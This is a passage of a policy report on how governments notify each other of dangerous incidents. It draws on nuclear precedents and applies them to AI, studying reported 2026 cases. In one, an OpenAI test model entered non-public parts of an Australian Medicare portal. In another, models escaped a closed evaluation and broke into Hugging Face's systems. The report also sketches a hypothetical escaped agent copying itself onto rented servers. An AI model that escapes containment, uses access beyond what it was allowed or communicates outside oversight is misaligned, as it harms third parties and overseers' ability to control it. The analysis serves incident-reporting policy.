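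The negotiators also dropped an article that would have required affected countries to send the IAEA their own measurements of contamination. Argentina's expert called the article vital for tracking the spread of a release. The convention therefore has no equivalent of the 1971 duty to report what a state's own instruments detect.

### Silence since Chernobyl

By 1998, no government had formally invoked the convention, according to the IAEA. Some had used the agency's emergency centre less formally, for instance to circulate information about an incident at a nuclear plant near St Petersburg in 1991.

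A clearer test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) write in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* that it was probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian nuclear reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used fuel. Atmospheric models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, Mayak. The IAEA asked 43 countries whether they knew of a cause, and none reported one. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any incident at its sites.

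Russian experts argued that an accident at Mayak would have left far more contamination around the plant. They set up an international commission, but ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission reached no joint conclusion. Hopp and colleagues then analysed an air filter from Vienna and found that its ruthenium matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Many countries run such reactors, but few reprocess the fuel. Together with the wind models, this makes Mayak by far the most likely source.

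In *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, thought the convention required the responsible country to come forward, but it also found no risk to people in France. A government that wanted to stay silent could therefore have admitted the release and still claimed that it had no "safety significance" abroad.

Russia relied on a different exception in August 2019, after an explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea killed five Rosatom employees. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that when the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. According to the Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation*, the United States later concluded that the Russians had been recovering a nuclear-powered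 cruise missile from the seabed.

If that is right, Russia's argument was weak. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and does not mention peaceful use, and in 1986 the Swiss expert welcomed its coverage of military facilities. Russia had better arguments. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources", which the convention covers only for certain uses. Russia also said that local radiation was normal, and it had no duty to report without a release that might matter to another state.

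Both cases involve Russia, so they may be better evidence about its government than about the convention. But they show how much room a vague threshold and a list of covered facilities give a government that would rather not report.

### What gives a concealed accident away

In 1986 and 2017, other countries learned of a radioactive release because the material reached their instruments. Without Soviet or Russian help, they could measure it, trace it back with weather data and, in 2017, identify the kind of fuel it came from. Moscow publicly admitted the 1986 release within a day of its detection abroad, but made no such admission in 2017.

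Missiles leave evidence too. Kimball (2022) reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the day after India's accidental BrahMos launch in 2022, while India was still silent, a Pakistani military spokesman named the Indian city the missile had come from.

A government can also interfere with the evidence. Two days after the White Sea explosion, Russian stations in the system that monitors the nuclear test ban began going offline. By 13 August only two of the seven were sending data. Russia blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister added that sending the data was voluntary.

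Some AI incidents would leave traces abroad. An escaped model that broke into foreign networks would generate log entries and unusual traffic, and perhaps payments for rented servers. It might even leave a copy of itself that investigators could examine. But these traces are much less useful than a radiation reading, for several reasons:

- Most of them sit in private companies' records, which no international network collects.
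- An intruder can delete or forge logs, and can route its traffic through other countries.
- An address shows which machine an attack came from, not who controlled the machine or whether anyone ordered the attack.
- A skilled human hacker, a human using an AI tool and a model acting alone may all leave much the same evidence.

Other incidents would leave no evidence abroad. If thieves copied a model's weights, or engineers lost control of a model for an hour inside their own data centre, foreign governments would probably have to rely on spies, leaks or the company's honesty. A government that hid such an incident would have less reason to fear exposure than the Soviet Union had after Chernobyl in 1986.

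### Rewriting the triggers for an AI incident

Ruhl has proposed an AI incidents agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement, whose triggers are easy enough to adapt on paper. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent escapes a test environment at an American company on a Friday night. By Saturday the company has found copies of it on 300 rented servers in Germany and Singapore. The copies have not damaged anything, and nobody knows what they are doing.

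Article 2 might be adapted into a duty to report "any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible loss of control of an AI system that could create a risk of war". The escape is certainly unexplained, but AI systems do unexplained things every day, whereas nuclear weapons very rarely do, so the condition about a risk of war would have to exclude nearly all incidents. The company's engineers cannot judge the risk of war, and officials who saw no damage would probably decide that there was none. "Unauthorised" is also less clear for an AI system than for a nuclear weapon. Only a few people can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, but an AI agent may have its user's permission to do something that its developer has forbidden.

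An AI version of Article 3 might require states to report "unidentified AI activity in critical networks". This would help in a case Ruhl imagines, where China notices that another country's AI system is amassing money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In the example, though, a German analyst might see only unusual traffic from rented servers, with no way of telling that an AI system was behind it. A better version would leave out AI and name the networks that matter, such as power grids and military communications. The original Article 3 already does this for missile warning systems. If an escaped model interfered with American or Russian warning systems and created a risk of nuclear war, the 1971 agreement would require a message, whatever the cause of the interference.

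Adapted to AI, the 1986 threshold might cover "an escape of an AI system that may cross a border and could be of safety significance for another state". Here the copies have plainly crossed two borders, but much ordinary AI use also crosses borders, because companies run their models on servers around the world. The copies could be in Germany only because server space there was cheap that night. "Safety significance" is harder to judge. Radiation has agreed units, such as the becquerel, which counts radioactive decays per second, and the sievert, which measures the likely harm to a human body. Even with these units, the negotiators of 1986 did not put a number in the treaty.

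AI has no such unit. Governments could count copies of a model, computing power, breached networks or money lost, but each figure would sometimes mislead. Three hundred idle copies may be harmless, while a single copy in a hospital's control system could kill people. The danger also depends on what the model can do, which its developer may not fully know.

The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed would not need a unit of measurement. A government would have to notify others whenever an AI incident led it to take emergency measures at home, such as ordering a data centre to shut down or telling power companies to disconnect equipment. Other governments would know that the sender took the incident seriously enough to act, even if nobody could yet measure the danger. In the example, if the United States ordered servers to shut down or alerted American power companies, it would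 have to notify Germany and Singapore.

This trigger also has weaknesses. A government could delay its emergency measures to avoid having to report them, or it might not learn of the escape until Monday. If the company quietly asked its hosting providers to delete the copies, no government would have acted, so none would have to warn anyone. The agreement would therefore have to count emergency measures by companies too, and each country would need a law requiring companies to report them.

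## Two AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

In June 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. In July, other models OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both incidents show who notices when a model misbehaves, whom they tell and how long it takes, though neither came close to a disaster. In the Australian case, the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and a faster link between governments could have cut about a week from that. Any larger reduction would have depended on OpenAI telling Washington sooner, which no reporting law clearly required it to do.

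### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the federal agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes spending figures through a web portal that many researchers use. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of OpenAI's explanation. The company said it was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

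The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal, where it read internal files and wrote some files of its own, still looking for the original figure.

OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's security to a fence that was not very high, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also said the breach was the first known case of an AI agent entering the Australian government's computer systems without authorisation.

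OpenAI's statement says its models also visited the websites of the New South Wales crime statistics office, the Victorian health department, and the federal Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These cases were milder, and the models tried but failed to get past access controls at the institute. By October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

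The model acted outside OpenAI's intentions, and the company could not stop it promptly because nobody there had noticed. This matches the behaviour expected in a loss of control, but the harm was much smaller than that term suggests. Elmgren and Koh's definition of an AI incident requires a danger that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, so a government applying it strictly would have had no reason to send a warning about the portal.

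### How 92 days passed

On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them. The table below adds a few dates from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. All dates are in Australian time.

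| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real |
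| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details, and officials get a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried gives 18 July, which must be a mistake.

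The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what its model had done, and another 29 before it wrote to Australia. The remaining nine passed within the Australian government.

OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review its earlier training and testing. In early October, the company said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not written.

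Kwon told the same hearing that OpenAI had waited to write because it wanted to understand more of the facts. This was reasonable, since a wrong warning can cause alarm or send engineers after the wrong problem, but the delay did not produce an accurate account. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. In a public statement later that month, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

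Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is not clear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

The nine days inside the government began when OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The agency checked the inbox only once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the email, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A weekend followed, and the agency's security staff did not confirm the weakness until Tuesday. The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the security team, but the agency did not ask it for details for twelve days.

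Services Australia already had a 24-hour cyber security operations centre, but the email went somewhere else. The Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 seems to have gone astray in much the same way.

### What a link between governments could have saved

A state-to-state link could not have helped during the first 54 days, because the company had not yet discovered the incident and a watch officer in Washington would have had nothing to forward.

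The NRRC could have shortened the 29-day delay, but only if OpenAI had first told the US government. If OpenAI had informed US officials on 12 August and the NRRC had sent a message to a counterpart in Canberra that evening, Australia would have been warned four weeks earlier. Most of that gain would have come from OpenAI's decision to tell someone, though, since it could have saved the same four weeks by telephoning Australia's national cyber security centre.

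A link would have helped most directly by shortening the nine days. A message from the US government to an office with someone on shift would not have sat in a tip-off inbox for a day and a half, and staff would have had less reason to doubt that the sender was genuine. They would still have had to test the portal for the weakness, and the receiving office would have had to know that Services Australia ran the portal. With luck, the whole process might have taken a day or two.

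The NRRC's design addresses about a tenth of the delay in June 2026, when the slowest step was noticing the incident. In another incident, if a developer noticed an escape within minutes and telephoned Washington within the hour, getting the message to the right foreign engineers could account for most of the delay.

The incident may also have been too minor to trigger a warning. A watch officer sends notifications when agreed triggers are met, and it is hard to think of an emergency trigger that would cover a look at unpublished health statistics. If the two governments had set the threshold low enough to catch it, they would also have had to deal with many similar cases. By 6 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Even if only a quarter of these notices had concerned organisations abroad, one company would in a few months have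 roughly matched the NRRC's cyber traffic from 2017 to 2022.

A low threshold has the advantage that governments would receive useful information even from minor breaches. On 12 August OpenAI had evidence from one such breach that a model could get into a foreign government's system without anyone asking it to, and other governments might have wanted to search their own logs for the same thing. That information would probably fit better in a regular exchange between technical teams than in an emergency message.

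### Whether Washington knew

There is no public sign that OpenAI told the US government about the Medicare breach before it wrote to Services Australia, or that the US government passed any information to Australia. Albanese raised the breach with Altman by telephone while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. OpenAI gave Australian officials their technical briefing, and Kwon flew to Australia to answer to parliament. As far as the public record shows, the Australian government dealt directly with a foreign company, with little involvement from that company's home government.

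Australia and the United States are allies that share intelligence every day, and Australian officials may well have privately called their American colleagues once they knew of the breach. But if the US government learned of it in September with everyone else, even a fully staffed NRRC would have had nothing to send in August. If the US government learned earlier and kept quiet, what it lacked was a decision to tell Australia, since the two governments already had plenty of secure lines.

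Australia trusted the United States, had a direct line to OpenAI and wanted its investment, since the company is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. The news still took three months to reach Australia. If the portal had belonged to the health authorities of a rival, China, and they had found the intrusion themselves, they would have seen American servers reading files on a government system. Washington might truthfully have answered that it knew nothing. That September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents.

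### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face happened after the one in Australia but became public two months earlier. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a closed test environment with some safeguards turned off so the results would reflect their real abilities. According to the company's technical report, published in August, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the hacking. The models got out of the closed environment, attacked parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems.

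Signs of trouble began in May, when the agents unexpectedly started communicating with one another through an internal tool. In early July they caused an outage. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their closed environment in late May and let the evaluation run. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said this in hindsight, and engineers who run thousands of tests must see plenty of odd behaviour that comes to nothing. But a rule requiring a report whenever a model escaped a closed environment would have applied in May, weeks before any outside system was involved.

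Hugging Face announced in July that it had "detected and responded to an intrusion", in a disclosure that the AI Incident Database quotes. OpenAI's report describes how it detected and investigated its models' unexpected behaviour. At the time, IAPS urged Congress in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* to ask which company had noticed first.

Hugging Face probably knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's staff were unaware of it for several days. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, adds that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing it quickly after that. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and OpenAI had the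 records that could identify the intruder, but for several days nobody connected the two.

The first officials to hear of the incident would therefore have received a report of an unexplained break-in. They could not have warned anyone about an escaped AI model, because Hugging Face did not yet know that one was involved. The date of its report to the authorities is not public, nor is any date on which OpenAI told the US government. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on its website on 21 July, and most foreign governments probably received no earlier warning.

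Unlike a confidential message, a public post reaches every government at once and needs no translation agreement or watch officer. But the company chooses when to publish and how much to reveal, and anyone who might want to copy the attack can read it too.

OpenAI's account also kept changing:

- On 29 July it added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done to other organisations, and that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, would assess the models' behaviour.
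- It later reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records.
- In September it wrote that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and now saw it as a case of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This is from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that it updates as the review goes on.
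- By late September it had notified dozens of organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The total passed 100 by early October.

Dubach argues that changes like these are not a failure as long as each correction is dated and explained. That seems right, and also applies to messages between governments. If the United States had sent a notification in July, it would have described a security breach at one company. By October the same incident had become part of a pattern affecting more than 100 organisations, with a different cause. The 1986 nuclear accident convention allows for such changes by having states report the "assumed or established" cause first and supply more data later.

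Three other developers had incidents similar to OpenAI's. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and that Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details. Meta also disclosed an incident. All four developers are American, so a duty to report to the US government would have covered all of them.

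### What developers have to tell governments

Several governments now require AI developers or network operators to report some incidents. The rules differ most in how much harm has to occur before an incident must be reported.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, and both incidents involved one. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI did not have to report the Medicare breach.

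SB 53 comes closer to covering the Hugging Face case. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It defines catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Evaluations designed to bring out such deception are excepted, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exception might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that breaking out of a closed environment is not deception, or that no catastrophe had become more likely. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules.

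New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to either incident. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. As amended, it follows California's definitions closely, so it would probably also leave out intrusions that hurt nobody.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the two American laws. But the act mainly concerns models on the European market and exempts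 much research and testing before release. Constantin notes that it may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify, depending on whether OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

China's closest equivalent is a general rule on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. These are by far the shortest deadlines, but they apply to the operator of the affected network. If Hugging Face and Services Australia had been Chinese operators, Hugging Face might have had to report within hours of finding the intruders, but Services Australia would not have reported anything because it had not noticed an incident.

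US federal law puts no comparable duty on AI developers. A 2022 law on cyber incidents covers attacks on critical infrastructure, but its duty falls on the organisation under attack, not on the developer whose model is attacking. Developers can tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models with them, but they don't have to. IAPS wrote that what policymakers learned about Hugging Face depended on voluntary disclosure.

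| Rule | Deadline | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Can the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not covered | Arguable | Only indirectly, since the state may pass it to the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not yet in force, and probably not covered | Not yet in force, otherwise arguable | No duty to send it |
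| European Union, AI Act and code | No undue delay; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code | Probably not covered | Doubtful for the internal model, possible for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement, but no duty |
| China, cybersecurity incident rule | One to four hours for most operators | Outside its reach | Outside its reach | No duty to send it |
| US federal law | None for AI developers | Not covered | Not covered | No report to send |

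Faster deadlines would have considerably shortened the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September, when Australia heard about the Medicare breach. If each law had covered the breach and its deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the European code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's. None of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because they all run from the day somebody discovers the incident.

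The reports would also have gone to authorities in New York, the European Union or California, none of which would have had to tell the Australian government. California may inform the US federal government, which may then inform a foreign government, but an official at each stage has to decide that it is worth doing. A US state has no foreign ministry and would have to leave any formal warning to the federal government. The European arrangement is more direct, but it depends on a confidentiality agreement with the country concerned.

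Australia is considering its own reporting duty for AI-related cyber incidents and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. An Australian duty would give a foreign company a reason to contact Canberra without waiting for Washington.

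OpenAI's voluntary practice is currently broader than any of these laws. The company says it prioritises cases where its models may have got past another organisation's security or disrupted that organisation's service, whether or not anyone was harmed. That would include the Medicare breach. But OpenAI sends these notices to the affected organisations, as it did when it emailed Services Australia, and relies on them to tell their governments.

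## The United States and China: unanswered hotlines and the 2026 AI channel

The American and Chinese governments already have several ways to reach each other in an emergency, but Beijing has often not answered. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents. By early December they had not announced who will run it, which events it will cover, or whether the side receiving a warning must reply. The record of the older lines is therefore the best available guide to how the new one might work in a crisis.

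### The lines that already exist

The two countries have a leaders' hotline, dating from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link of 2008, which requires 48 hours' notice. They also have the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular talks between their militaries about how their ships and aircraft behave near each other, but not a phone line. At the latest session, in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, officers reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

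A less famous line, used to warn of satellite collisions, is more like an AI warning link than any of these. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese security policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Mishra (2024), in *China: Nuclear Crisis Communications and Risk Reduction*, that when two satellites are about to collide, the American military's space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterpart directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Neither side wants a collision, and the receiver can check the warning against its own tracking data and move a satellite without anyone having to admit to anything. An AI warning would usually be harder to check and more embarrassing to send, but the space line shows that Beijing will accept a direct link between specialists on a narrow subject.

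### Four silences and one useful call

Elmgren and Koh list four occasions when the telephone lines failed:

- In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered.
- In 2001 an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. Again, nobody in Beijing answered the hotline.
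- In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but it cancelled several other military dialogues in protest and left the link dormant.
- In 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who did not come to the telephone.

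The best-known success is the reassuring call over the defence line in 2020 that Ruhl describes.

The Belgrade bombing is the closest of the five to an AI accident. The United States said it had hit the Chinese embassy by mistake, much as a state might say that its AI system had acted without orders. It had strong reason to explain the mistake quickly to a furious government. The hotline was only about a year old, so unfamiliarity may have caused some of the trouble, but the Chinese leadership evidently saw no advantage in taking the call.

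In 2020 the Chinese side was frightened, and the Americans were offering information it wanted. In the other four cases Beijing had a grievance, and a friendly conversation could have looked like excusing Washington. An AI incident could provoke either fear or grievance. Chinese officials watching an unexplained intrusion spread would probably want to hear from Washington immediately. If the intrusion had already killed people, they might refuse to talk.

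Five cases in 24 years are a small sample. American officials who wanted better lines had reason to publicise the failures, and ordinary calls seldom make the news. Still, the lines went unanswered during some of the most dangerous moments between the two countries in that period, which is when they were supposed to be used.

### Why Beijing does not pick up

One reason is that China uses silence to show displeasure. Elmgren and Koh interpret the 2022 cancellations this way, and Beijing has done the same with Taiwan. Zhao recalls that China and Taiwan set up a high-level hotline in 2015, when Taiwan had a president who leaned towards unification. China suspended it the next year, as relations were getting worse, after Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party took office.

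A message's route inside the Chinese system probably matters too. According to Zhao, a telecommunications directorate in the party's Central Office handles the leaders' hotline. Messages on the defence line reportedly go first to the same directorate, in the Zhongnanhai leadership compound, and it decides which military body should get them. Zhao warns that few details are public.

If that is right, the people who receive an American call can pass it on but have no authority to answer it. An official who spoke before the leaders had settled on a position would take a large personal risk. This would help to explain China's response in 1999 and 2001, when the leaders first had to agree on what had happened and how angry to be. With a notification centre, by contrast, both governments have agreed on the form of the message years earlier.

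Chinese and Western officials also disagree about which military behaviour is risky, and Zhao says this is a major reason for China's reluctance. If Beijing thinks the danger comes from American patrols near its coast, then preventing a crisis means reducing the patrols, and a better hotline for use after a collision may even make them easier to continue. An American admiral who expects the patrols to continue will care much more about the hotline.

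The two countries' accounts of a recent meeting show this difference in emphasis. On 2–3 November 2026, officers and officials from both countries met in Washington for their fourth working group on crisis communication and prevention. The US Department of War's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentioned additional channels and ways to communicate "expediently and effectively". The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentioned carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and properly managing differences. The accounts don't contradict each other, but the American one described communications procedures, while the Chinese one described a political relationship that should make such procedures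 less necessary.

In June 2024, Zhao advised agreeing on general principles before operational details. He thought Chinese leaders would more readily accept a principle, such as keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that this might then encourage their bureaucracy to discuss how to apply it. Five months later, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control of such decisions. So far, there is no public sign that this has led China's bureaucracy to hold such discussions. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear whether either country had followed up on the statement.

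None of this means that China is unwilling to communicate. Zhao says it prefers private talks with the other government when it is really worried about escalation, and keeps multilateral meetings for publicity. In the early 1970s, before it had direct contact with Washington, it sent messages through Pakistan and Romania. He also thinks Chinese officials have long considered crisis prevention and management useful to discuss, though they are reluctant to discuss most other nuclear questions.

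### Missile launch notices

China does regularly notify Russia, a former rival that is now a partner, of missile launches. The two countries signed a notification agreement in 2009, China's first bilateral arms control agreement, according to Maloney (2024) in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*. They extended it in 2020 for another ten years. It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only if they fly towards the other country. The American-Russian agreement of 1988 has no such condition.

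China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, but on 25 September 2024 it gave Washington 24 hours' notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The test was apparently its first there in over thirty years. China also told Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese coast guard. A Pentagon spokesperson welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction, and the United States gave notice of one of its own tests that November.

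The good practice did not last. China gave only short warning before its submarine missile test of 6 July 2026. Beijing may have meant this as a signal, or its navy may have been more secretive than its land-based missile force. American officials could not tell which from the notice alone, because no agreement fixed how much warning to expect.

Maloney proposes a binding arrangement requiring 24 hours' notice of strategic missile tests, separate from any limit on China's growing arsenal. The wider American proposal, for notices among all five recognised nuclear powers, had not won agreement by May 2026. Officials have not publicly said who objected, but China had not signed up, and its July test gave no sign that it soon would.

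In 2024, Chinese officials prepared a launch notice for Washington to the same 24-hour standard that Russia and the United States use, so the obstacle is probably not technical. China has not promised to give notice every time, and a voluntary AI channel would have the same weakness.

### From the Beijing summit to Bessent's proposal

The two governments had already held general talks on AI. In November 2023 they recognised the need for official talks, and the first round took place in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest and the nuclear statement of November 2024 the main achievement. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After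 Trump Visit*. China seemed to regard the talks, like earlier ones on climate change, mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Elmgren and Koh report that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol was meant to prevent misuse and would not by itself have given either government a way to warn the other.

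By then, the two countries' trade teams had taken over coordinating AI, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis attributed the change to the trade teams having the most frequent and stable contact after many rounds of tariff talks. It also predicted that the subject matter would shift towards trade, particularly export controls.

According to Asia Times, after Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue in July, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Commentators do not make policy, but an American warning about a runaway model would reach officials who had been reading such arguments for months.

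The proposal for an incident channel became public on 20 September, when Bessent spoke to reporters after a weekend in New York with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier who runs the trade talks. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, appeared with him and talked about a new Board of Trade and which goods might get lower tariffs.

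China's account was much vaguer. The state news agency reported only that the two teams had discussed issues "relating to AI" as part of consultations on trade and the economy (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes only general remarks by Xi on AI. He said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". He also told Trump that they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. The AI part of the readout does not mention incidents or warnings.

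### Two statements with different words

When the summit ended on 25 September, the channel's future was unclear. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items.

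Each government described the channel in one sentence. In the American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is the same except that it uses "AI" instead of "SI". With the word "establish", both governments were promising to set up a channel later, not announcing one that was ready to use.

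SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use the term in its own list of results.

In practice, both governments probably mean the same technology. But "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so one could read the American text as covering only the most advanced systems. If a poorly protected customer service agent attacked a bank, that might then be an AI incident but not an SI incident. A literal Chinese translation of an American notice about an "SI incident" might also lead the reader to think that the Americans had lost control of a machine smarter than any human.

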